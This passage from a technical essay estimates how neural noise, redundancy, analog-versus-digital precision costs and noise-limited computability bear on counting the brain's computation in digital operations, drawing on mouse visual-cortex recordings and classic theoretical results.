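If each neuron alone estimates the angle with a standard deviation of 20°, and the shared error has a standard deviation of 1°, then 100 neurons give an error of 2.2°, 1,000 give 1.2° and 10,000 give 1.02°. The correlation between two neurons' estimates in this example is only 0.0025. Measuring it over 300 trials would give a standard error of about 0.06, over twenty times the correlation itself, so recordings of pairs can't show whether neurons share an error this small.

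The information that a population of cortical neurons carries must have some limit. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* points out that the cortex gets its information from a much smaller population of sensory neurons and cannot have more than it receives. It remains uncertain whether the information levels off within the first few thousand cortical neurons or much later.

### Recordings from thousands of neurons

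Three groups addressed this by imaging V1 in awake mice with calcium-sensitive dyes or proteins, which reveal the activity of many cells at once.

Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, imaged 1,031 to 2,191 cells in each of five mice while the animals watched striped patterns tilted 30° left or right of vertical. They measured how well a weighted sum of the cells' activity separated the two patterns by calculating d′, the distance between the average responses divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If noise is independent between cells, the square of d′ should grow in proportion to the number of cells. It grew this way when the team shuffled the trials separately for each cell, which destroys noise correlations. In the unshuffled data, the square of d′ levelled off above about 1,000 cells.

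The average correlation was 0.06, but most of the shared noise did little to obscure the stimulus. The largest pattern of fluctuation was about ten times as strong as any other, but it was almost perpendicular to the signal, so it didn't resemble the effect of a change in stimulus. Much weaker patterns that lined up with the signal limited how precisely the population could encode the stimulus. Rumyantsev and colleagues used data from five more mice, which saw tilts of 6°, to calculate that V1 activity could just distinguish tilts of 2.4° to either side. Behavioural studies of visual acuity suggest 2.3°, though the team says the match is probably a coincidence.

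Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time and extrapolated. Their measure was Fisher information, which for a small change in the stimulus is one divided by the variance of the best estimate. They fitted

1 / information = 1 / (c × N) + 1 / limit,

where c is the information that each neuron would add without the shared error. A plot of 1/information against 1/N should be a straight line, and it should meet the vertical axis above zero if a limit exists. It did in every session. The team estimates that 95% of the information about a pattern's direction of motion requires tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in V1.

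Much of the difference between the estimate of tens of thousands of cells and the plateau at 1,000 comes from how a plateau is defined. Rumyantsev and colleagues fitted a formula of the same form. By their criterion, 800 to 1,500 cells are enough to detect that information is levelling off, but the formula has reached only two-thirds of its limit at that point. Reaching 95% of the limit would take about 7,600 to 14,000 cells.

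The third result is harder to reconcile with the others. Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021), in *High precision coding in visual cortex*, recorded up to 50,000 neurons and could use V1 activity to distinguish angles 0.35° apart. With activity from areas that receive input from V1, they could distinguish angles 0.37° apart. The mice themselves needed a difference of 29° to tell two angles apart.

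| Recording | Neurons at once | Smallest difference distinguishable from the activity | Does information level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumyantsev and colleagues | 1,031–2,191 | 4.8° (2.4° to either side) | yes, above about 1,000 |
| Kafashan and colleagues | 273–386 | about 15° | yes, by extrapolation |
| Stringer and colleagues | up to 50,000 | 0.35° | no sign of it in the recorded range |

The criteria for "distinguishable" differ, and Kafashan's patterns had only 10% contrast, which makes them hard to see. But these differences seem too small to explain a gap of more than fortyfold.

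Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reanalysed recordings by Stringer's group from five mice, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons each. They split the noise into perpendicular patterns and ranked these by strength. In a large population, the strength of the pattern with rank i is proportional to i^−(1 + α), and its alignment with the signal is proportional to its strength raised to a power γ. A high γ means that the strongest noise lies mostly along the signal. Moosavi and colleagues prove that information levels off only if γ exceeds

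(2 + α) / (1 + α).

In one mouse, α was 0.164, so the critical value of γ was 1.86, and the measured γ was 1.42. With these values, information in a large population grows as N^0.52. Ten times as many neurons would provide 3.3 times as much information, a gain of 0.86 bits, compared with 1.66 bits if the neurons were independent. Correcting for the limited number of trials lowered the average γ to 1.26, and γ remained below the critical value in every mouse.

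Moosavi and colleagues also tested the method that Rumyantsev's team had used, which first reduces the population's activity to a few dimensions. It produced a plateau even for simulated neurons whose information had no limit, which is a serious problem for Rumyantsev's 2020 result. Kafashan's result faces a milder objection, that a saturating curve can fit the first few hundred neurons well even if no limit exists. But Moosavi and colleagues also extrapolate, since they estimated γ from groups of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, and they accept that the retina supplies finite information. Their analysis makes an early plateau in V1 doubtful but doesn't show where the real limit lies.

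All these mice watched passively. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* reports that in monkeys judging depth, the harmful correlations do limit how much information about depth pairs of neurons in a higher visual area carry.

The discount doesn't depend much on which of these results is used. Dividing 180° into steps of 4.8° takes about 5 bits, and steps of 0.35° take about 9. Either way, one short number could replace the information about the angle in tens of thousands of neurons. If the model only has to match the mouse's behaviour, steps of 29° are enough and take less than 3 bits, though the animal may use the finer information for something the task didn't test.

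### How much true copies save

The discount is valid for true copies, meaning neurons that carry the same quantity, carry nothing else and send it to the same targets. The six photoreceptors that drive each large monopolar cell in a fly's eye come close. One number could replace all six if it had about 1.3 extra bits. (Extra copies can also protect against errors in logic, but that is a separate use of redundancy.)

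Replacing 1,000 neurons with one number doesn't divide the arithmetic by 1,000, even if the neurons are true copies of one another. If each neuron fires once per second and reaches the same 1,160 targets, the average implied by the reference tally, an event-by-event model performs 1.16 million additions per second. A model with one shared number must multiply that number by each target's weight at every update. At 100 updates per second, this takes 116,000 MACs, or 232,000 FLOP, per second, which is a fivefold saving. In general, the saving factor is half the number of spikes the group fires between updates.

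In bit-operations, this saving disappears, because an 8-bit MAC takes 80 one-bit steps and an 8-bit addition takes 8. Updating the shared number less often restores some of the saving. At ten updates per second, sharing the number reduces FLOP by a factor of 50 and bit-operations by a factor of 10.

The model also updates only one voltage instead of 1,000. For integrate-and-fire neurons with 1 ms steps, this reduces the computation for voltages from 4 million FLOP per second to 4,000. The total, including the 100 updates per second to the targets, falls by a factor of about 22.

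### Neurons that carry several variables

Many neurons have mixed selectivity, which means that their activity depends on several variables at once. Take two neurons whose activity, apart from noise, is

A = x + y

B = x − y.

Suppose one neuron encodes x + y and another encodes x − y, with independent noise of equal variance. Half their sum gives x and half their difference gives y, each with half the noise variance of a single neuron. A model of the pair still needs two numbers. An experiment that varies only x could make one neuron seem redundant, because both would respond identically. If 1,000 neurons carry linear mixtures of 50 variables, the model needs at least 50 numbers, so merging neurons reduces the count by a factor of 20 at most.

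Experiments with striped patterns vary only one variable, so they can't show how many variables V1 neurons share. Still, Kafashan and colleagues found that the neurons were not interchangeable even for direction of motion. The most informative 30% or so of the cells for telling 0° from 45° provided 90% of the information for that comparison, but only about 55% for telling 45° from 90°. A model that kept only the best cells for one comparison would do poorly on the other.

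Recordings that Moosavi and colleagues cite provide stronger evidence. The number of reliable dimensions in the mouse cortex's ongoing activity kept rising up to about a million neurons, whereas it would have stopped rising much earlier if the neurons were copies of a few variables. Some of this activity reflects the animal's movements and internal state, and it is nearly perpendicular to the responses to images, so the same cells can carry both. Some of these dimensions may not matter for behaviour, but the data give little support for assuming that the cortex contains large groups of true copies.

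### Spikes that correct each other's errors

The averaging formulas also assume that each neuron's spikes are at least partly random. *Predictive Coding of Dynamical Variables in Balanced Spiking Networks* (Boerlin, Machens and Denève, 2013) describes a network in which a neuron fires only if its spike improves the population's representation of a signal. Each neuron's voltage is equivalent to a prediction error, the difference between the signal and the estimate from recent spikes. When the error is large enough, one neuron fires. Its spike corrects the estimate, and fast synapses lower the other neurons' voltages so that they don't also fire to correct the same error.

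Suppose a group of neurons should fire a total of 50 spikes in 100 ms. If the neurons fire independently at random, the total has a standard deviation of about 7 spikes, or 14%. If each spike corrects the remaining error, the total can stay within about half a spike, or 1%. The relative error is then inversely proportional to the number of spikes instead of its square root. Under ideal conditions, using 1,000 neurons instead of one would add about 10 bits of precision, compared with about 5 from averaging.

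Many neurons in such a network could make the same correction, so each would still look noisy, like either neuron of the interchangeable pair in Brette's argument. *Rescuing the spike* (Denève, 2013) attributes single neurons' variability to this interchangeability and concludes that such networks are not equivalent to firing-rate models.

If the cortex works this way, a digital model could still replace the population with the variables it represents, but it would need more bits per variable than the noise of single neurons suggests. A model that keeps the individual neurons can't replace their spikes with random ones drawn at the same firing rates, because that would destroy the corrections and leave only the precision that averaging provides.

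This code depends on synapses that act almost instantly, so delays make it harder to achieve in a real brain. If the correction takes a millisecond to arrive, several neurons may fire in response to one error and overcorrect. *Optimal noise level for coding with tightly balanced networks of spiking neurons* analyses how delays degrade the code.

The mouse recordings don't directly support error correction either. Shuffling the trials should make an error-correcting code less precise, because it separates each spike from the errors it corrected, but shuffling increased the information in both Rumyantsev's and Kafashan's data. This doesn't rule out error correction, because a network could track its input almost perfectly while the input contained errors from the eye, and shuffling would remove those shared errors too.

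### Counting the noise only once

Neural noise can justify using fewer bits per operation or fewer operations, but applying both reductions in full counts the same noise twice.

Suppose 1,000 neurons carry the same signal with independent noise, and each has an SNR of 1, which gives half a bit per reading. A model that keeps them separate can store each reading in about 1 bit, for a total of 1,000 bits. A model that merges them needs only one number, but that number needs more precision than a single reading because averaging reduces the noise. Its SNR is 1,000, so it carries about 5 bits. Storing it in 1 bit would leave only 2 levels, when the group can distinguish about 32.

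To avoid the mistake, the estimator first decides what each number in the model represents, then calculates its SNR, and then chooses its width. Averaging doesn't remove shared noise, so shared noise still affects the choice of width. With a noise correlation of 0.1, the merged number in the example has an SNR of 9.9 and carries only 1.7 bits.

Mixed selectivity also changes the result. If the same 1,000 neurons carry 50 variables of equal strength, with independent noise, each variable has an SNR of 0.02 in a single neuron and 20 in the whole group. This gives 2.2 bits per variable, or about 110 bits for all 50, whereas 5 bits would be enough if the neurons were true copies.

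## What an analog operation costs in digital form

A neuron adds thousands of synaptic currents without an addition circuit, because the currents flow into the same cell and its membrane responds to their total. Wires also add currents. Where two currents meet, the current that flows on is their sum (Kirchhoff's current law). A digital chip needs many parts to do the same addition, and the number depends on how precise the sum has to be.

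The basic unit of digital addition is the full adder, a circuit that adds one column of a binary sum, including the carry. *Lecture 10 Arithmetic Circuits* (Teman, 2021) shows a version with 32 transistors. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes a chain of eight, or 256 transistors, while the analog circuit uses a junction between two wires. Adding wider numbers also takes longer, because the carry has to pass through every adder in turn.

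Analog multiplication is almost as simple. The current through a resistor is the voltage across it times its conductance, so one resistor multiplies, and its junction with other wires adds the product to a sum. An open ion channel does this too. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, digital multiplication takes hundreds of transistors. This is about right for 4-bit numbers. Multiplying them takes 16 one-bit products at 6 transistors each and 12 full adders at 32 each, for a total of 480 transistors. An 8-bit multiplier of the same design has about 2,200.

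### How the costs grow with precision

These comparisons flatter the analog circuit because they count parts and ignore noise. Suppose a circuit stores a number as the voltage on a capacitor. Thermal motion makes this voltage fluctuate, and the variance of the fluctuation, as the engineer Tobi Delbruck explains in his notes on noise, is exactly

noise variance = kT / C,

where C is the capacitance, T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. For a signal whose voltage has a standard deviation of V, the SNR is therefore CV²/kT. The energy needed to charge the capacitor is also proportional to CV², so the SNR rises in proportion to the energy. Since b effective bits require an SNR of 4^b − 1, the cost is

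analog cost ∝ 4^b − 1,

and each extra bit takes about four times as much energy.

A signal with a standard deviation of 10 mV carries 4 bits if the noise is 0.63 mV and 8 bits if the noise is 0.039 mV. At body temperature, the 4-bit signal requires a capacitance of 0.011 picofarads and the 8-bit signal requires 2.8 picofarads, about 256 times as much, because each additional bit requires four times the capacitance. Similarly, when precision comes from averaging repeated readings, each additional bit requires four times as many readings.

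Cressman and Sarpeshkar (2026), in *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems*, give the same rule for a wider range. If thermal noise is the limit, 16-bit analog addition needs (2^8)², or 65,536, times the resources of 8-bit addition, while digital addition needs only twice as much. The table shows how the resources needed for each grow relative to their value at 4 bits.

| Operation | 4 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits |
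|---|---|---|---|
| Analog, limited by thermal noise | 1 | 256 | 17 million |
| Digital addition (grows with b) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Digital multiplication (grows with b²) | 1 | 4 | 16 |

Only the digital rows matter for an estimate of the brain's computing power. If the estimator assumes 8 bits where the brain has 4, the estimate for digital multiplications will be four times too high. The analog row matters for the brain itself, because the extra precision would take 256 times the resources, which is a strong reason for the brain to do without it.

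### Where analog stops being cheaper

Analog computation uses less energy than digital computation at low precision and more at high precision (Sarpeshkar 2012, *Ultra Low-Power Biomedical and Bio-Inspired Systems*). Cannell, in *Brain Efficiency*, estimates that the two use the same energy for multiplication near 8 bits, counting all the charge carriers in a digital multiplier, including those in its wiring.

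The crossover, the precision at which analog and digital operations use equal resources, depends on the resources needed for a one-bit digital step. Suppose that at b bits of precision, an analog multiplication uses 4^b units and a digital one uses D × b², where D is the number of units for a one-bit step. The crossover is at 8 bits if D is 1,024, and falls to 5.9 bits if better manufacturing cuts D to a tenth of that. The crossover also depends on the operation. A digital addition uses D × b units, so if D is 1,024 and analog addition uses as much as analog multiplication, the crossover for addition is at 6.3 bits. Analog resource use grows so steeply with precision that even a tenfold error in D moves the crossover by only about two bits.

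Smaller transistors have reduced the energy used by each digital step, but they don't help analog circuits in the same way. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on the Precision of In-memory Architectures*, calculate that for one common analog design, newer manufacturing processes lower the highest achievable SNR and raise the energy needed for a given SNR. This moves the crossover towards fewer bits, though feedback and calibration can move it the other way. The crossover for silicon is therefore weak evidence of where it lies for ion channels and membranes.

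### The precision of analog processors

Engineers who build analog chips for neural networks face the estimator's problem directly, because they need to know which digital width matches a noisy analog operation. Garg, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks*, define the effective number of bits as the width at which rounding causes the same typical error as the analog noise:

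effective number of bits = log2(range / (√12 × noise)),

where the noise is a standard deviation. This can exceed the number of effective bits from information theory. A Gaussian voltage with a standard deviation of 3.87 mV and noise of 1 mV carries 2 bits of information per reading. But a digital format that covers four standard deviations on either side of the mean has a range of 31 mV, and the formula then gives 3.2 bits. The extra 1.2 bits go to covering values that rarely occur. For choosing a simulator's number format, 3.2 is the better guide.

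Garg and colleagues tested the definition on ResNet50, an image classifier. They simulated thermal noise in each layer, then removed the noise and ran each layer at the matching digital precision. The accuracy was nearly the same, although rounding errors and thermal noise have different distributions. The match worsened at extremely low precision. This is good evidence that a digital operation of the right width can replace a noisy analog one, at least for this kind of network. But ResNet50 passes signals in one direction, so the test doesn't cover feedback, where small errors can build up as they did in the simulated neurons.

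The range of the signals varied from layer to layer, so the same hardware noise gave layers different precision, with an average of 4.8 bits in one simulation. The layers that needed the most precision didn't necessarily get it. Garg and colleagues propose repeating an operation and averaging the results, with more repeats in sensitive layers. In their simulations, this used up to 89% less energy than uniform precision for image networks, and 24% less for BERT, a language model. With the same precision in every layer of a network, some networks needed 34 times as much energy per multiply-accumulate as others, which is a difference of only about 2.5 bits by the fourfold rule.

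Gonugondla and colleagues studied in-memory computing, in which the circuits that store the weights also do the arithmetic. In their main example, each memory cell passes a current that represents a weight for a length of time that represents an input. The charge that flows is the product of the two, and the charges from all the cells add up on a shared wire. This is close to what synapses do on a dendrite. Noise comes from differences between transistors, imperfect timing and thermal fluctuations, and the voltage clips when it reaches the end of its range. Adding bits to the digital inputs or output can't recover precision lost in the analog part.

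In their model, the energy falls by a factor of 3.3 each time the SNR falls by 6 decibels (a factor of four in power, or about one bit). Thermal noise alone would give a factor of 4. They also cite earlier work that found common image networks need an SNR of 10 to 40 decibels to stay within 1% of their full accuracy. That range is 1.7 to 6.6 bits by the Gaussian formula, and the upper end happens to equal Koch's limit for a neuron's voltage. The energy differs about 390-fold between the two ends, at a factor of 3.3 per 6 decibels. A wire can also sum twice as many products for every 3 decibels of SNR that the designer gives up, so a circuit with many inputs has to accept less precision.

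Vendors sometimes claim much higher analog precision. One quoted in the Communications of the ACM article claims up to 27 bits of information on a single wire. Thermal noise makes this implausible as a measure of precision, because 27 bits would require an SNR of 4^27. At room temperature, that would take about 75 microjoules per reading, several hundred million times the energy available to the brain per synaptic event. The figure may instead be the width of the exact digital result that the wire replaces. Multiplying 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adding 2,048 products gives a number with 8 + 8 + 11 = 27 bits, but most of those bits are unnecessary. Gonugondla and colleagues show that for 7-bit inputs and weights, where the exact sum has 16 to 20 bits, an 8-bit output is precise enough for their target if it clips the rare values beyond four standard deviations.

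### Many wires of moderate precision

Because precision on a single wire takes so many resources, splitting a number over several wires can take fewer. Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, argues that the most efficient computer is a hybrid that spreads information over many wires, with an optimal SNR on each. The optimum exists because every wire also has a fixed overhead, such as the circuits that pass a carry to the next wire. The table shows 8 bits divided among different numbers of wires, assuming a fixed overhead of 100 units per wire.

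| Wires | Bits per wire | Cost of precision | Total with fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 65,536 | 65,636 |
| 2 | 4 | 512 | 712 |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 464 |
| 8 | 1 | 32 | 832 |

In this example, the design that uses the fewest resources is between fully analog and fully digital. With a fixed overhead of 1,000 units per wire, it would be two wires carrying 4 bits each.

Hybrid circuits also restore their signals at intervals. Noise builds up as an analog signal passes through successive stages, whereas a digital circuit resets each signal to a clean 0 or 1 at every stage. A circuit with 16 levels can similarly restore a signal by moving its voltage to the nearest level. If each stage adds noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the spacing between levels, the signal is closest to a wrong level about 32% of the time after 25 stages without restoration. With restoration after every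 stage, the chance of any error in 25 stages is about 1 in 70,000.

Cressman and Sarpeshkar illustrate the scheme with a circuit that detects when it has received more than 4,095 pulses. A digital version uses 12 one-bit units. An analog version uses one capacitor, and each pulse adds 1/4,096 of the charge needed to reach a threshold, so the capacitor and its amplifier must be precise to 12 bits. The hybrid version has three 4-bit units. Each counts to 16, then resets and fires a spike that adds one to the next unit. Since 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, the last unit fires on the 4,096th pulse. By the fourfold rule, the single capacitor requires 4^12, or about 17 million, resource units, while the three smaller ones require 3 × 4^4 = 768. The hybrid circuit only has to detect the final spike, not measure the charge inside any unit. Cressman and Sarpeshkar cite an adder of this type on a working chip.

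Each of these units resembles an integrate-and-fire neuron, which is part of Sarpeshkar's case that the brain is an analog-digital hybrid. In the neuron, synaptic currents add up in analog form, and the spike is all-or-nothing. He thinks this arrangement probably helps explain how the brain runs on 12 watts. *Neuronal Spike Generation Mechanism as an Oversampling, Noise-shaping A-to-D converter* (2012) develops the related hypothesis that a neuron converts its summed current into a spike train that receiving neurons can decode with a simple weighted sum. Such a converter has to sample faster than its input changes, which is consistent with the observation that spikes are timed about ten times as precisely as dendritic filtering would seem to require.

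There is strong evidence that neurons mix analog and digital signaling, but much weaker evidence that they get Sarpeshkar's savings from it. A spike restores the size of the signal but not its timing, so timing errors can still accumulate from neuron to neuron. The savings in the counter also depend on place value, because a spike from the first unit is worth 16 pulses and one from the second is worth 256. Neurons that respond to the same stimulus seem to carry overlapping information instead. If they simply average out their noise, each further bit takes four times as many neurons, the same scaling as in analog computation. Networks in which each spike corrects the remaining error would need only twice as many spikes for each further bit.

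### Cannell's estimate of 100,000 charge carriers

Thermal noise also sets a minimum for the number of charged particles in an analog operation. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell claims that an analog multiplication equivalent to 8 bits needs about 100,000 charge carriers, such as electrons or ions. The derivation treats each carrier as a switch that fails with probability ε. With N carriers, the maximum information is log2(N) bits, from which Cannell subtracts the entropy of the random failures:

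bits = log2(N) − 0.5 × log2(17.08 × N × ε × (1 − ε)).

(The number 17.08 is 2πe, from the entropy of a Gaussian distribution.) At the brain's voltage of about 70 mV, Cannell puts ε at 0.06 or more. With ε = 0.06, 17.08 × ε × (1 − ε) is 0.96, or almost 1, so the formula reduces to

bits = 0.5 × log2(N), or N = 4^b.

For 8 bits this gives 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounds up to 100,000. A simpler calculation gives the same answer. If carriers cross a membrane independently and at random, a count that averages N crossings has a standard deviation of √N, so the SNR is N. Eight bits require an SNR of about 65,000, and therefore about 65,000 carriers.

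The arithmetic is therefore correct, but the result isn't a minimum for analog multiplication in general. If ε were 0.01, about 11,000 carriers would be enough, though each would need roughly 1.6 times as much energy, assuming that errors become exponentially rarer as the energy per carrier rises. Total energy would then fall by a factor of about 3.5. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed 8 bits. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for hippocampal synapses and acknowledges that most synapses are well below 8. The formula gives 1,024 carriers at 5 bits and 256 at 4 bits.

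About 100,000 ions cross the receiving membrane in a typical synaptic transmission, which Cannell considers supporting evidence. This match is probably a coincidence, because the ions don't act independently. They all depend on whether a vesicle releases its transmitter. At a release probability of 0.2, most spikes let in no ions, so the event is far from 8-bit precision however many ions flow when it succeeds. A simpler explanation for the large number of ions is that they have to charge the cell. Raising the voltage of a neuron with a capacitance of 100 picofarads by 0.5 mV takes about 300,000 elementary charges, whatever the precision of the signal.

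### Physics, function and task

Even a correct count of charge carriers isn't a count of digital operations. The three pulse counters differ by a factor of more than 20,000 in the analog resources they use, but they all compute the same function, and a simulator can replace any of them with a 12-bit binary counter. The lowest bit of that counter flips at every pulse, the next at every second pulse, and so on, so the counter averages about two flips per pulse.

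A digital model can reproduce the device's physics, its input-output function to a chosen precision, or only what the task uses. For each option, the table gives the number of digital operations per synaptic event and multiplies it by the reference rate of 1e14 events per second.

| What the model reproduces | Bit-operations per event | Reference tally, per second |
|---|---|---|
| Physics: 65,536 carriers, at one step each | 65,536 | 6.6e18 |
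| Function to 8 bits: a MAC with a 16-bit sum | 80 | 8e15 |
| Function to 4 bits: a MAC with an 8-bit sum | 24 | 2.4e15 |
| Task that needs only a fixed weight added to an 8-bit sum | 8 | 8e14 |

The first row is far too low for a physical simulation, which would follow each ion through many small movements. Cannell accepts in the comments on *Brain Efficiency* that closely emulating a brain could take arbitrarily more computation than the brain performs. Cressman and Sarpeshkar describe a chip that uses the natural noise of its transistors to imitate random chemical reactions. They claim that in over 50 years no digital supercomputer has sped up the exact version of this simulation, which must process reactions one at a time. But a network model that needs only the number of vesicles released can leave out the chemistry.

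Digital operations are harder to count when the analog function isn't simple arithmetic. Analog devices can compute whatever their physics provides, so a channel whose opening depends exponentially on voltage computes that exponential with no extra steps. At low precision, a program can imitate this with few operations by looking up the answer in a table. A function of one 4-bit input needs 16 entries, and a function of two needs 256. But the table grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so it is useless for a dendrite on which a hundred synapses affect each other's currents. The operation count then depends on whether the interaction has a structure that a program can exploit. The smaller model of the pyramidal neuron exploited such structure with its branches and slow memory variables.

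Performing a circuit's task needs no more digital operations than reproducing its input-output function with sufficient precision, because a model that reproduces the function will also perform the task. It could need far fewer if the task doesn't depend on most synaptic events, but finding out requires knowing what the circuit is for, which can't be learned from measurements of noise and charge.

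## What noise takes away from the power of analog networks

So far, every conversion has relied on the assumption that a finite number of bits can replace an analog quantity, which in theory could be false. A network whose synaptic weights are exact real numbers, with infinitely many digits, can solve problems that no digital computer can solve in any amount of time. If brains worked this way, no number of FLOP/s would be enough to match them.

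### One weight that encodes an infinite table

The usual standard for what digital computers can do is the Turing machine, an idealized computer with a finite program and an unlimited memory tape. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved that a network of 1,058 neurons can run any program a Turing machine can. At each step, every neuron in their model computes a weighted sum of the other neurons' values and any input, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. The weights are rational numbers (ratios of whole numbers).

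Since the number of neurons is fixed, the unlimited tape has to fit into the digits of their values. Siegelmann and Sontag write a string of bits as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The string 101 becomes 0.313 in base 4, which is

q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

A neuron reads the first bit by computing 4q − 2 = 1.4375, which clips to 1. The network then removes that bit by computing 4q − 2 × (bit) − 1 = 0.4375, which is 0.13 in base 4 and encodes the string 01. Reading again gives 4 × 0.4375 − 2 = −0.25, which clips to 0. The network adds a bit at the front by dividing q by 4 and adding 1/4 for a 0 or 3/4 for a 1. The unused digits leave gaps between the possible values of q. Because q is always below 1/2 for a string that starts with 0 and at least 3/4 for one that starts with 1, the network can read the first bit without distinguishing nearly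 equal numbers.

With rational weights, the network can't do anything that a computer can't. A real weight, however, can contain infinitely many digits that follow no rule. Imagine a numbered list of all computer programs, and a weight whose nth digit records whether the nth program ever stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this question for every program. A network with this weight could answer it by shifting the digits along until it reached the nth. (Nobody could build the network, because choosing the weight would require knowing the answers.)

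Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, use a more general table. For each input length, it describes a logic circuit that gives the right answer for all inputs of that length. They write these descriptions one after another in base 9, using only even digits, to form a single weight. Sixteen neurons retrieve the right circuit, and fewer than 1,000 others carry out its logic.

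If the number of steps may grow exponentially with the length of the input, such a network can solve every yes-or-no problem about bit strings, including those that no computer can solve. If the number may grow only polynomially, the network can solve exactly the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) point out that this class contains some but not all of the functions that computers can compute, so the infinitely precise weight doesn't make every hard problem fast to solve.

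### How many bits a computation of limited length needs

The 1994 paper also proves that for a computation of T steps, a number of bits proportional to T is enough precision for each weight and each neuron's value.

The proof follows the rounding errors from step to step. Let L be the number of neurons plus the number of input lines plus 1, and let W be the largest weight plus 1. One step can multiply an existing error by at most L × W, so T steps can multiply it by at most (L × W)^T. The network's yes-or-no output remains correct as long as the final error is below 1/4, which requires about

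T × log2(L × W) bits,

plus a few more. A network with five neurons, two input lines and weights no larger than 1 has L = 8 and W = 2. Each step then takes log2(16) = 4 bits, and a computation of 100 steps takes about 400. An equivalent digital circuit needs a number of gates proportional to at most T³, because each of the T steps multiplies numbers with about T bits, and each multiplication takes about T² gates.

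In *Bounds for the Computational Power and Learning Complexity of Analog Neural Nets*, Maass (1997) proves a similar result for networks without feedback. If the neurons' response function consists of straight-line segments, rational weights with a polynomial number of bits can replace arbitrary real weights.

The bound assumes that every step amplifies errors as much as the weights allow, so most networks need fewer bits. A leaky membrane, for example, shrinks errors over time. But a network that uses the base-4 encoding does need many bits, since storing a 100-bit string in one neuron takes 200 binary digits. Koch's limit of 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage would allow a string of only three bits.

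### Noise limits the network to finite memory

Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, asked what such networks can compute when noise disturbs their state at every step. Their test was whether a network can recognize a "language", meaning any set of strings. The network reads a string one symbol at a time, then accepts or rejects it. Noise may cause mistakes, but the probability of a correct answer must exceed 1/2 by a fixed margin for every string, however long.

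A language is regular if a machine with a fixed, finite number of internal states can recognize it. The set of strings with an even number of 1s is regular because the machine needs only two states, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. The set 01, 0011, 000111 and so on is not regular, because the machine must count the zeros to check that there are equally many ones, and a long enough string has more zeros than any fixed number of states can count.

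Maass and Orponen prove that a noisy network can recognize only regular languages. This holds no matter how small the noise is, even if the weights are exact real numbers and the network has unlimited time. The noise may depend on the state, and different neurons may share it. The proof requires only that the network's state stays bounded and that the probability density of the noise is reasonably smooth.

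A noisy network can be described by the probability distribution of its state. Noise smooths this distribution, and only finitely many smooth distributions over a bounded range can differ noticeably from each other. If two input strings lead to nearly the same distribution, no later input can make them easier to tell apart, so the network must treat them alike from then on. The network can therefore distinguish only finitely many groups of input strings, like a machine with finitely many states.

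The theorem also applies to networks of noisy spiking neurons. Maass and Orponen describe the state of such a network by the times of its recent spikes. They suggest a window of 30 ms for a biological network, with at most 15 spikes per neuron.

They also prove a positive result for bounded noise, which never moves a neuron's value by more than a fixed amount. For every regular language, there is a network that recognizes it without errors if the bound is small enough. To see why, suppose a neuron stores a bit as 0 or 1. Noise shifts its value at each step, and the neuron then moves to whichever of the two is closer. If the noise is always smaller than 0.5, the neuron never loses the bit.

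### Why Gaussian noise erases the past

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so a large enough disturbance will eventually flip the stored bit. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, this happens with probability 2.9e-7 per step. Flipping a bit with probability p has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2p, and a single coin toss erases all the information the bit carried about the past. With 1 ms steps, the chance of at least one coin toss reaches one half after about 20 minutes, and the bit is then correct only 75% of the time.

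Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, generalize this argument to whole networks. They assume noise that can carry the network from any state to anywhere in some large region. Each step then has at least some probability c of sending the network to a random state that doesn't depend on its previous state. If two strings begin differently but end with the same r symbols, their acceptance probabilities differ by at most (1 − c)^r. Once this bound is smaller than the required gap between accepting and rejecting, the beginning can't affect the answer.

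The network can therefore recognize a language only if a finite list of short strings and a finite list of endings define it. For example, it can recognize strings that end with 0, but not strings that begin with 0. Michael Rabin found the same limit in 1963 for finite machines with random transitions in which every state can lead directly to every other. *On probabilistic analog automata* extends both noise theorems to a broader class of machines.

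| Strings to recognize | No noise | Small bounded noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending with 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| Beginning with 0 | yes | yes | no |
| With an even number of 1s | yes | yes | no |
| Any number of 0s, then equally many 1s | yes | no | no |

Experiments with trained networks also suggest that noise removes strategies that depend on fine gradations in activity. In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019), networks that a theoretical analysis had classed as finite-state machines solved a task that needs more than finite memory. Adding a little noise to their activity seemed to prevent them from solving it. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports that noise makes a network's activity form stable clusters, which correspond to the states of a finite-state machine.

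### Reliable logic from unreliable parts

Maass and Sontag also show how to protect a feedforward network from noise without adding gates. Multiplying all its weights and thresholds by a large enough factor makes the signals much larger than the noise. A brain can't do this freely, because stronger signals take more energy.

In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), John von Neumann proposed using more parts instead of stronger signals. He considered logic gates that give the wrong output with probability ε. His method, multiplexing, replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires that should all carry the same bit, and every gate with N gates. To combine two bundles, the designer pairs their wires at random and connects each pair to its own gate.

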